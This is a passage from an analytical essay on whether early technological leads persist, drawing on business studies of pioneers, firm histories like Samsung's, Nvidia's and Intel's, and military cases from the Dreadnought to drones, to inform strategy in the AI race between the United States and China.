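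Smaller safety measures use up far less of a lead than pacing does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates have asked for would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. This estimate is a good reply to the claim that safety rules in general would lose the race, but it is little help in judging a 15% cap on research.

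People who reject pacing mostly fear that America could never recover a lost lead. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of Anduril, which makes AI-driven weapons. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps build better AI, so Brose thinks a country could lose "a lead that is never recoverable".

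This is the self-accelerating case in Sytsma's simulations for RAND, in which a small early lead often became enormous. If Brose is right about how AI will develop, slowing down could be a terrible mistake. But the signatories of the July letter fear that people won't be able to control AI that improves itself that quickly. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

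The choice then depends on how much the extra time would improve safety. Suppose spending the lead would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%, but raise the chance of losing the race from 10% to 30%. Spending it makes sense only if a disaster would be more than four times as bad as losing. If the same delay cut the chance of disaster to 5%, spending the lead would make sense if a disaster would be more than a third worse than losing.

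## Do early leads last in commercial markets?

The case for each of the five strategies depends on four disputed questions: how quickly leads fade, whether anyone can foresee when the decisive period will come, whether slowing a rival gains useful time, and whether waiting makes a dangerous technology safer for everyone. The longer leads last, the stronger the case for moving first rather than following. Building capacity early makes sense only if the builder can guess roughly when it will need that capacity. Companies have faced the first two questions many times, so their history is a good place to look for answers.

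### Early surveys of pioneers

In the 1980s the evidence for moving first looked strong. Much of it came from studies using PIMS, a large database in which managers described their own businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail* reports that average market shares in these studies were about 30% for pioneers, 19% for early followers and 13% for late entrants. More than 70% of market leaders were pioneers.

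Pioneers also had larger market shares in a separate database, ASSESSOR. The second firm to enter a market could expect 71% of the pioneer's share and the third firm 58%, which would give the pioneer about 44% of a three-firm market. The magazine Advertising Age also looked up 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 and found that 19 were still first in 1983.

These surveys left out firms that had failed, a problem called *survivor bias*. Suppose ten pioneers each open a new market, five go out of business, and the other five each end up with 20% of their market. The pioneers' average share is 10%, but a researcher who surveys only the surviving firms will report 20%.

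The managers also decided for themselves whether their business was a pioneer, and 52% of all the managers said it was, including direct competitors in the same market. That makes the 70% figure less impressive.

### Counting the failures

In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis tried to avoid both problems by using records written while each market was young. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books covering 50 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders. Old records can name unexpected pioneers. In the 1960s, the magazine Financial World praised Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising".

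They defined a pioneer as the first firm to sell a product in a new category, and the early leader as the firm with the largest market share when the category began to grow quickly. The table shows what had happened to both by about 1990 in the 36 categories they analysed in full.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Had failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market | 11% | 53% |

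Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. In categories that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years, and the typical pioneer led for only five years.

Golder and Tellis found that pioneers had an average market share of 10%, compared with 30% in the surveys. About half of that gap comes from including pioneers that failed, since the survivors averaged 19%. The sample should have favored pioneers, because they chose seven of the categories for having famous ones, such as Xerox and Polaroid.

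The table doesn't show that a firm should enter late, though, because early leaders are by definition firms that had already succeeded, while pioneers are counted whether or not they succeeded. A fair comparison would also count the later entrants that never became leaders.

Golder and Tellis looked at about 500 brands in 50 categories, or ten per category. If order of entry made no difference, the pioneer would lead about 10% of the time and have an average share of no more than 10%. The actual figures were 11% and 10%. By this rough comparison, going first neither helped nor hurt. If the categories had many more brands than the study covered, pioneers did somewhat better than average.

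Failure here also means only that a brand stopped selling in the category under its original name. Its owner may have made good profits before then.

### Who was first, and at what

The results depend on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower, because 3M sold a copying machine in 1950 and Xerox didn't enter until 1959. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copiers. Reclassifying Xerox alone would raise the share of pioneers that still led from 11% to 14%.

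Both views are reasonable. Buyers may well have seen plain-paper copying as something new. But if a researcher defines markets narrowly enough, every leader becomes a pioneer, and no evidence could count against moving first.

Whether pioneers appear to keep their lead also depends on how success is measured. VanderWerf and Mahon reviewed the research in 1997 and found that 54 of 66 statistical tests favored pioneers, but tests that measured market share were much more likely to favor them than tests that measured profits or survival. Market share overstates a pioneer's success because a firm with no competitors starts with the whole market. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, the advantage disappeared when VanderWerf and Mahon set aside market share and several other questionable choices of method.

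Pioneers may also differ from followers as firms. Companies that spend heavily on research are more likely to go first, while those good at marketing tend to enter later. A skilled pioneer might have done just as well if it had entered a few years later. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) found in *Swift and Smart* that among makers of hard disks, only pioneers with strong technology benefited from going first. Pioneers with weak technology were less likely to survive than firms that came later.

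### How long the profits last

Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, compared the profits of pioneers and later entrants, and allowed for the possibility that firms that choose to go first differ from those that don't. Pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. They kept an advantage with customers, but in the long run their higher costs outweighed it.

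A pioneer can have higher costs than later firms because it still uses its original equipment, or because they copied its methods without paying to develop them. Boulding and Christen found that a pioneer could stay ahead permanently if it had patent protection, a strong market position, and customers who learn little about the product over time.

A firm can be right to move early even if it knows its advantage will eventually reverse. Suppose going first adds $1 million a year to its profits for 13 years and then reduces them by $1 million a year forever. The gains and losses balance at an interest rate of about 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. At 10%, going first is worth about $4.2 million.

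The figure of 12 to 14 years probably flatters pioneers, however, because it comes from the PIMS database, which leaves out those that failed.

Leads can last even longer in groceries and other frequently bought goods. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, studied surviving brands in 34 such categories. The longer a pioneer had the market to itself, the bigger its market-share advantage, and the second brand took more than two decades to eliminate that advantage.

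Pioneers now get much less time without competitors. Agarwal and Gort studied 46 major product innovations and found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986 (cited in Lieberman and Montgomery). Copying is also cheaper than inventing. Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators spent about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, and that they had copied 60% of patented innovations within four years.

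### Why the belief survives

Many managers still believe that being first is enough, though they have good reason to doubt it. For *Believing in First Mover Advantage*, Bolton surveyed 4,819 managers and executives, who on average agreed that the first mover has a significant advantage. Those who read more business magazines agreed more strongly.

Bolton also tested whether counter-examples would change people's minds. In one experiment, 85 marketing professionals read about two firms developing the same new product, one due to launch in six months and the other in a year. When asked to invest in one of them, 81% chose the earlier firm, compared with 53% of those who had first listed examples of going first and failing.

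Experiments with students gave similar results. Some students read that curling teams, which slide stones across ice, do better by playing second. This slightly weakened their belief that the first firm into a market would win, but they still favored that firm. Telling students that the later firm was run by entrepreneurs, which they considered an advantage, made them roughly neutral between the two firms.

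These experiments show that the belief is hard to shift, but they don't show that it is wrong. The professionals knew almost nothing about the two firms except their launch dates, so an investor who had read only the studies of market share might sensibly have picked the earlier one. Managers could go wrong by using the same rule when they know much more, for instance that the technology is about to change.

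### The pace of the market and the technology

Studies disagree partly because they cover markets that change at different speeds. Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) argue in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* that early leads last when both the market and the technology change slowly, and that rapid change in either weakens them.

Rapid market growth helps followers because they can find new customers instead of winning over the pioneer's. If a market doubles every year, first-year buyers make up only an eighth of it three years later. If it grows by 5% a year, they still make up 86%. Followers in a growing market can also gain experience quickly, and the pioneer is less likely to have tied up all the suppliers and sites. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage* says that seizing scarce resources is appealing in theory but rarely gives a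 firm a large advantage.

A change in technology can make a pioneer's experience and equipment obsolete. This may be why two thirds of the durable-goods pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sample failed, compared with 28% of pioneers in goods such as soft drinks and detergent. *Entry Timing Strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) cites a study that found no advantage from going first in security software, a fast-changing industry.

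*The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) tested the theory on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European countries between 1998 and 2008, as the industry moved from second-generation (2G) to third-generation (3G) networks.

In their model, being first added 4.4 percentage points to an operator's profit margin in each period before 3G and 1.6 points after it. Since profits carry over from one period to the next, this implies a lasting gap of about 16 points before 3G and 6 points after. The effect of 3G on market share was much smaller. Faster market growth reduced the pioneers' advantage in market share but had no clear effect on their advantage in profits.

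The simple averages show a similar pattern. Pioneers' margins were 33 points higher than followers' in 1999 and 11 points higher in 2008. Part of that change would have happened without 3G, because many followers were new in 1999 and still paying to build their networks. 3G narrowed the pioneers' lead, but they stayed ahead throughout.

Fosfuri and colleagues describe research by Christensen and others on the *dominant design*, the version of a product that most makers eventually adopt. The research found that firms were more likely to survive if they entered in the three years before this design emerged. Firms would struggle to time their entry this way, because nobody can date those three years with confidence until the design has become dominant. Averages also don't show what managers knew when they had to decide, so it helps to look at some individual decisions.

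### Samsung and the memory slumps

In February 1983 Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, committed the company to making DRAM, the main kind of computer memory chip, and was prepared to spend at least $100 million. American and Japanese firms had been making DRAM for over a decade. Samsung licensed a design from the American company Micron and had a working 64-kilobit chip by the end of the year.

Then the market collapsed, and the price of a 64-kilobit chip fell from around $4 in 1984 to about 30 cents in 1985, far less than Samsung spent to make one. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, left the business that year. Samsung kept building factories, and by 1987 its chip business had lost well over $100 million.

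Prices then recovered, helped by a 1986 trade agreement that discouraged Japanese firms from selling cheaply in the United States. Samsung had new factories ready. It became the world's largest DRAM maker in 1992 and stayed in first place until its Korean rival SK Hynix overtook it in early 2025.

Building in a slump makes sense because a chip factory takes around two years to complete. A company that orders a factory when chip prices are low can open it when prices are high and competitors that cut back have little to sell.

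Irwin and Klenow found that little of the experience gained in making one generation of chips carries over to the next, so a head start in one generation can't by itself explain Samsung's 33-year lead. Lieberman and Montgomery point to reinvestment. Samsung entered DRAM as a late follower but went on to pioneer many new generations, each time earning high profits before competitors arrived and spending them on the next generation.

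In 1985 Samsung could have known that memory prices had fallen and recovered before, but not when they would recover this time or that a trade agreement would help. It could take the risk mainly because it belonged to a large group with profitable businesses in other industries.

The story may also reflect survivor bias, because other memory makers spent heavily and got into trouble. Hynix (now SK Hynix) had to be rescued by its creditors in 2001, and Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 with debts of about $5.5 billion.

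### Nvidia and CUDA

In November 2006 Nvidia, then mainly a maker of graphics chips for video games, announced CUDA, a set of programming tools that let people use those chips for other calculations. It built CUDA support into its ordinary gaming chips, which made them more expensive to produce and did little for most gamers.

Nvidia didn't report the cost of CUDA separately, but its total research spending rose from about $550 million in the year to January 2007 to about $910 million three years later. It lost money in two of those three years, and its share price fell by more than 80% between late 2007 and late 2008. The financial crisis and a batch of faulty chips also contributed.

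Nvidia's big reward came from neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain, which hardly anybody had in mind as a use for its chips. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two Nvidia gaming cards in about six days. Demand still took years to build. Nvidia's sales to data centres were only $339 million in the year to January 2016, but reached $115 billion in the year to January 2025.

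In 2006 Nvidia could see that some scientists were already using graphics chips for simulations, even though the chips were awkward to program. It had also hired Ian Buck, who had worked on this problem at Stanford. It couldn't have foreseen how important neural networks would become, since most AI researchers were then working on other methods. But Nvidia didn't have to know who its customers would be to be right that many people would want to do huge numbers of calculations at once.

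Being first can't explain much of this success, because Nvidia's rival ATI released programming tools for its own graphics chips at about the same time. Nvidia kept improving CUDA and supporting its users for years before there was much money in it.

CUDA also had the kind of compatibility that helps early leads last. Lieberman and Montgomery describe research by Wang and colleagues on products that become more useful as more people adopt them. Pioneers in these markets survive longer if each new generation of products works with the last but not with competitors' products. Programs written with CUDA generally keep working on newer Nvidia chips but are expensive to move to another company's chips.

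### Intel, TSMC and extreme ultraviolet light

Chip makers print circuits with light, and a shorter wavelength allows finer detail. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the machines they replaced at the leading edge. Intel backed the technology early, helping to start an American research programme in 1997. In 2012 it agreed to put about $4.1 billion, mostly through share purchases, into ASML, which was developing the machines. That was more than the combined commitments of TSMC and Samsung.

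Intel was nevertheless late to use EUV. It designed its 10-nanometre process, planned for 2016, around the older machines, which had to print the finest layers in several steps. Intel couldn't make 10-nanometre chips in large numbers until 2019. Its first products made with EUV went on sale in December 2023.

TSMC also used the older machines for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. It used EUV for a few layers in 2019 and for many more in 2020. By then it had overtaken Intel, which had led the industry for decades. In 2023 Intel's manufacturing business lost $7 billion, and its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, partly blamed the earlier decision not to use EUV.

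Intel's original decision was easier to defend than its outcome suggests. In 2013 EUV was already years behind schedule, and its light sources produced only tens of watts when chip makers needed around 250. Earlier generations of chip-printing machines also gave reason for caution. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study by Adner and Kapoor in which machine makers were unsuccessful when they moved to a new generation before other suppliers had solved problems with the masks and light-sensitive coatings.

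Intel had a much stronger case for changing course by 2017, when ASML had demonstrated a 250-watt EUV light source and Intel's own process was already late. TSMC had left itself an easier way to switch. It could sell 7-nanometre chips made without EUV and add the new machines once they worked, so it didn't need to predict correctly when they would be ready.

Samsung announced production with EUV in October 2018, some months before TSMC, but TSMC won far more of the customers. EUV also can't explain all of Intel's trouble, because Intel's 10-nanometre process was ambitious in several other ways and TSMC's first 7-nanometre chips succeeded without EUV.

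### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and increasingly dense chips. The new one was meant to reason, understand speech and translate languages by applying logical rules to stored facts, with many processors working at once.

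Other governments took the project seriously. The United States announced its own programme in 1983, with plans to spend about $1 billion over ten years, and Britain set aside £350 million for a similar effort.

The Japanese project cost more than $400 million and produced working machines, one of them with 512 processors. But the machines didn't hold conversations or translate well, and companies showed little interest in them. When the main project ended in 1992, the government offered its software for free. Ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough to do most of what the special machines could do.

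The choice of method was reasonable in 1982. Many leading researchers thought logical rules were the most promising route to AI, and some companies were starting to use programs based on them. Nobody could have been confident that neural networks would do better, because the computing power and data they needed didn't exist yet.

The planners had less excuse for betting on special hardware, because they knew that ordinary chips were improving quickly. If speed doubles every two years, ordinary computers become 32 times as fast over a ten-year project, and the special machine has to beat those faster computers. The project's three stages gave its managers two natural points, in the mid and late 1980s, to move the software onto ordinary machines, but they stayed with the special ones.

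Like Japan's Fifth Generation project, Nvidia spent years on chips that could do many calculations at once before AI researchers had much use for them. But Nvidia could sell its chips to gamers in the meantime, while the Fifth Generation machines would have almost no buyers unless programming with logical rules caught on.

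## Do early leads last in military technology?

Governments will pay more than any company would to copy a new weapon, because falling behind may mean losing a war rather than losing customers. Early leads in military technology can therefore be short. Britain had modern battleships for almost three years before Germany did, and the United States had atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union did.

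### Why Britain built the Dreadnought

In 1905 Britain had far more battleships than any other country, and its policy was to keep at least as many as the next two navies combined. It then built HMS Dreadnought, which made all its existing battleships look out of date. Dreadnought entered service in December 1906 with ten 12-inch guns, while older battleships usually had four. It was also the first battleship with turbine engines, and could sustain almost 21 knots.

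Britain had previously preferred to wait and follow. *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) describes a late Victorian policy of building conservative designs in batches while other navies experimented. British shipyards were the fastest and cheapest in the world, so if a rival developed something useful, Britain could get its own version to sea first.

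Admiral Sir John Fisher became the professional head of Britain's navy in 1904 and changed its policy, partly to avoid being beaten to a battleship armed only with big guns. The Admiralty knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies had plans for such ships, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Japan started building one in May 1905, five months before work on Dreadnought began, but it was short of 12-inch guns and had to fit a mixture of sizes. Britain's old fleet would have lost much of its value even if Britain had not built Dreadnought.

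Fisher also had to save money. A policy summary he put together in 1907 treats cost-effectiveness as the ship's main advantage, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Britain's naval budget fell from nearly £37 million in 1904–05 to about £31 million in 1907–08.

### How quickly Germany followed

Germany's naval attaché in London reported Britain's plan for the battleship HMS Dreadnought early in 1905, and by autumn Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had decided to match it. Germany's first ship of this type entered service in October 1909, 34 months after the Dreadnought.

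This table counts dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the year they entered service. Battlecruisers had similar guns to dreadnoughts but less armour and more speed. The British figures include one ship that belonged to Australia.

| Year | New British ships | New German ships | British total | German total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1907 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
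| 1909 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 1910 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 1911 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| 1912 | 8 | 4 | 22 | 13 |
| 1913 | 5 | 4 | 27 | 17 |
| 1914, to the outbreak of war | 2 | 0 | 29 | 17 |

(Germany commissioned one more battleship a few days before Britain entered the war.)

Britain's lead over Germany in time shrank from 34 months for each country's first ship to about 14 months for each country's 17th. But its lead in number of ships grew from one in 1906 to 12 in 1914.

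The jump in 1912 came from a panic in 1909. Germany had raised its building rate to four ships a year in 1908, and the British public demanded eight new dreadnoughts at once. The government ordered all eight, and most entered service in 1912. Germany couldn't keep up, because its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908 and it had to pay for Europe's largest army. Britain stayed ahead mainly because it had more shipyards and could afford to use them. By 1914 its naval budget had passed £50 million.

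### Blunder or genius?

The American historian Arthur Marder asked whether Dreadnought was Fisher's "blunder" or his "genius". The main argument for blunder, as Sandhaus gives it in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, is that the ship erased Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opening. The political scientist Michael Horowitz agrees that it helped newer navies. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010), he argues that Germany, though inferior at first, gained on Britain because it had no large, ageing fleet to replace.

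Germany doesn't seem to have gained much. When war broke out, Britain had roughly 40 of the older battleships and Germany had 22, a ratio of 1.8 to one. In the new types the ratio was 1.7 to one, so Britain had spent a great deal of money to rebuild about the same superiority.

Marder sided with Fisher and saw Dreadnought as central to preparing the navy for Germany. Later historians doubt that this was the plan. Jon Sumida stresses the shortage of money, and Charles Fairbanks points out that Marder hardly discusses the battlecruiser. In *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Ross argues that Fisher expected torpedoes to make battleships too vulnerable and wanted to rely on submarines and battlecruisers instead. The 1905–06 budget fits this account, since it included four armoured cruisers (the type that became battlecruisers) and only one battleship. On this view, Dreadnought was a demonstration of new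 technology, and the mistake was building dozens more.

Fisher had good reason to think the old fleet was about to lose its value, but waiting might have worked too. The first American ships of the type weren't finished until 1910, and Dreadnought had taken only 14 months to build. Britain could perhaps have kept its old superiority for another three years and still outbuilt everyone. That would have depended on its shipyards responding in time and on Germany not starting first.

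### The atomic monopoly

The American atomic monopoly lasted from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, and Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes forecasts of its length as a crucial influence on policy. The forecasts varied enormously:

| Who made the forecast | When | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science | 1944 | A capable country could reach the American position in three or four years |
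| General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project | 1945 | The Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | A determined country would need about five years |
| The CIA | July 1949 | A Soviet bomb was most likely in mid-1953, and possible by mid-1950 |

The scientists' prediction was close. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and that the United States and Britain controlled most of the world's good uranium ore. But the Soviet Union found ore in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. It also had spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and its first bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved one or two years, so the monopoly would probably have ended by 1951 or 1952 even without it.

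For much of that time the United States had very few bombs and had barely begun to build the capacity to use them. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In early 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission found parts for perhaps seven bombs, none of them fully assembled, and putting one together took 39 men more than two days. The stockpile reached about 170 only in mid-1949, weeks before the Soviet test.

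### Why the United States didn't strike first

Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's ability to make them. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control.

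The military case for an atomic attack on the Soviet Union was weak. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the bombing would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but wouldn't by itself bring surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun much of western Europe.

George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* points out that the people most afraid of the Soviet Union were also the most reluctant to threaten war before the United States had more bombs, because they thought Stalin might accept the loss of a city or two and fight on. Overestimates of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last also made waiting look safer.

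Preventive war also faced a moral objection. In April 1950, NSC-68, the US government's main statement of Cold War strategy, called it "generally unacceptable to Americans." The Soviet Union had the bomb by then, and NSC-68 also expressed doubt that an atomic attack would make Moscow give in.

The atomic monopoly got the United States less than its leaders had hoped. It didn't stop the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of Berlin that June. Truman answered the blockade partly by sending bombers to Britain, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

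The atomic bomb let the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million by 1947 and still promise to defend western Europe. It may also have deterred a Soviet attack, though nobody can be sure that Stalin was planning one.

The United States kept its advantage after losing its nuclear monopoly. It tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1952, three years before the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet stockpile didn't overtake the American one until the late 1970s. As with the battleships, the follower soon had the weapon but took much longer to match the leader's numbers.

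### Money and reorganisation

According to Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory*, a military lead lasts longer when the new way of fighting costs a lot or requires armed forces to reorganise, because it then spreads slowly.

| | Little reorganisation | Major reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads quickly, so the first mover gains little | Favours young or flexible organisations, even poor ones (suicide bombing) |
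| **High cost** | Favours rich states (early nuclear weapons) | Few can follow, so the lead lasts longest (aircraft carriers) |

Dreadnoughts belong in the bottom left. They were expensive, but a navy that already had battleships knew roughly how to use them. Any state that could pay for them could therefore follow, as Germany did.

The first mover doesn't always get the benefit. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. Its admirals had built their careers on battleships and saw a carrier's planes mainly as spotters for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.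 Most countries don't try, and instead buy submarines and anti-ship missiles to use against carriers.

Horowitz adds that technologies with civilian uses spread faster. Only armed forces want stealth aircraft, but businesses all over Europe wanted railways in the nineteenth century, so no army could keep them to itself for long. Prussia still gained an advantage by working out first how to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph. Adoption matters more than invention here, as it does in Ding's argument about general technologies.

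The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance because, as Horowitz admits, it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

### Weapons too complicated to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons has become much harder since Dreadnought's day, because weapons are now so much more complex that a copier no longer saves much time or money. Imperial Germany could build a ship comparable to Dreadnought within a few years, but China has struggled to match American fighter jets despite spying and access to global suppliers.

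The American F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts that must all work together. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a plane with one engine. Much of the knowledge needed to reach that standard is in the heads of experienced engineers. In War on the Rocks, they quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

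Stealth fighters are a fairly good fit for the argument that complexity makes a lead last longer. The American F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, at first with Russian engines. The American lead was 12 years, compared with less than three for Dreadnought. But the United States has since lost its lead in numbers of this type of aircraft. It built fewer than 200 F-22s, and China is now thought to have around 300 J-20s.

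Complexity may not be the only reason early leads last. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019), Robert Farley argues that governments need export controls because the technical barriers aren't high enough. He also points out that states can buy advanced weapons, as China did with Russian engines, so a follower doesn't have to copy everything itself.

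### When a fading lead tempts a state to fight

A country that expects rivals to catch up has a reason to act while it is still ahead. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows why this can lead to war even when both sides know a peaceful deal would be better.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year for ten years. A war would cost each state 1, and the winner would take everything from then on. The leader has a 70% chance of winning if it fights this year but only a 30% chance if it waits until next year or later.

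If the leader fights now, it can expect

0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

If it keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is 1. From next year its rival need offer no more than the leader could gain by fighting then, which is

0.3 × 9 − 1 = 1.7

Peace is therefore worth at most 2.7, and the leader attacks.

A deal that gave the leader 7 of the 10 and the rival 3 would suit both states, because the rival can expect only 2 from a war. But the rival will be the stronger side next year and will then have no reason to keep its promise. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds that this problem underlies several other explanations of war, and stresses that the shift in power has to be large and rapid. In this example, if the leader's chance of winning fell only to 67%, peace would be worth slightly more than war.

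Germany's generals reasoned this way before 1914. They expected Russia to complete a big expansion of its army by 1917, and their chief of staff had said in 1912 that if war was unavoidable, it should come sooner. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera calls such periods windows of opportunity and vulnerability.

A leader can also try to bargain before its advantage fades. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Neither trusted the other to keep its side of the bargain later, so the talks failed.

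In the example, the leader would do better by going to war than by keeping the peace unless war did it at least 6 in damage. War between nuclear powers would probably do far more damage than that, provided that each could hit back after being attacked (a *second-strike capability*). Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, therefore expects states that are confident in this capability to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. AI could weaken that confidence, for example by improving surveillance enough to find hidden missiles and submarines.

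Analysts disagree about how much a state would gain by building AGI first. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the military advantages would be uncertain and smaller than people expect. But in Fearon's model a state acts on its expectations, so a government that believes, even wrongly, that its rival's AI is about to become decisive has a motive for war, or for the sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous.

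### American policy on military AI

The United States has chosen speed. The Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memo on 9 January. The memo calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and orders officials to:

- put the newest AI models into use within 30 days of their public release
- start seven projects, from drone swarms to office software, and demonstrate them within six months
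- measure how quickly each project gets AI into use, and report monthly
- set up a board that can waive any internal requirement not set by law

The memo also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't behave as its users intend. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy for warships and Marine units repeats this judgement.

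In Horowitz's terms, this is an attempt to avoid the Royal Navy's mistake with carriers. The department can buy the same models as any American company, so its main problem is reorganising itself, which it has found hard before. Horowitz's 2018 article notes that the air force, dominated by fighter pilots, was hesitant about drones, and that the armed forces failed to fund the X-47B, a promising drone that could land on carriers by itself. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the official in charge of military research, says the department has long made too little use of AI.

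Speed also carries a risk that the memo plays down. Horowitz (2026) argues that people tend to overrate a technology when it is new, and so are less likely to look for its mistakes. Under a rule that puts every model into use within 30 days, soldiers will always be working with AI they have had little time to understand. That matters much more for choosing targets than for office software. The memo's measures of speed and use won't show whether the AI makes good decisions, though the memo also calls for measuring effects on missions.

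The memo doesn't explain how long any advantage would last. Rivals can study and imitate a model that the public can use. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, questions whether breakthroughs in American laboratories can still give the armed forces a lasting, exclusive advantage. If they can't, quick adoption is about the only advantage left. That would support the memo's emphasis on speed but give little reason to expect "dominance".

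### China's hope of changing lanes

Chinese military writers distinguish three stages of warfare: mechanised, "informatised" (based on computers and networks) and "intelligentised" (based on AI). China's 2019 defence white paper says intelligent warfare is on the horizon. In his 2022 report to the Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

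The stages matter because a change from one to the next gives a follower a chance to overtake the leader. Chinese writers compare this to overtaking on a bend, or to changing lanes to overtake. China would need decades to match the United States in carriers and submarines, but those strengths might count for less in a new kind of warfare. Tirpitz's Germany had a similar opportunity when HMS Dreadnought reduced the value of Britain's existing fleet. Germany still lost the race, because Britain could also build the new ships and had more shipyards.

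FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes how China repeatedly turns civilian AI advances into military ones through state projects, competitions and purchasing schemes. FPRI thinks the American projects could beat this system by learning faster and replacing failures sooner, but warns that they could also fail in practice.

Chinese experts are less confident about military AI than the slogans suggest. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 59 Chinese articles on military AI and found many worries about poor data, unreliable systems and weak networks. China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have little recent combat experience. None of this shows how quickly those forces are adopting AI, which is hard to judge from published writing.

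### How quickly drones have been copied

Wars provide better evidence, and in recent ones armed forces have copied one another's drones very quickly:

| Innovation | First user | Copied by | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones controlled through an optical fibre, which radio jamming can't stop | Russia, 2024 | Ukraine | Less than a year |
| A separate branch of the armed forces for drones | Ukraine, 2024 | Russia | Less than two years |
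| Cheap long-range attack drones like Iran's Shahed, which Russia began using in Ukraine in 2022 | Iran | United States | Three years |

In the last case, the world's strongest military power, the United States, copied a weapon from a much weaker one, Iran. American forces sent their version to the Middle East in December 2025 and used it against Iran in 2026.

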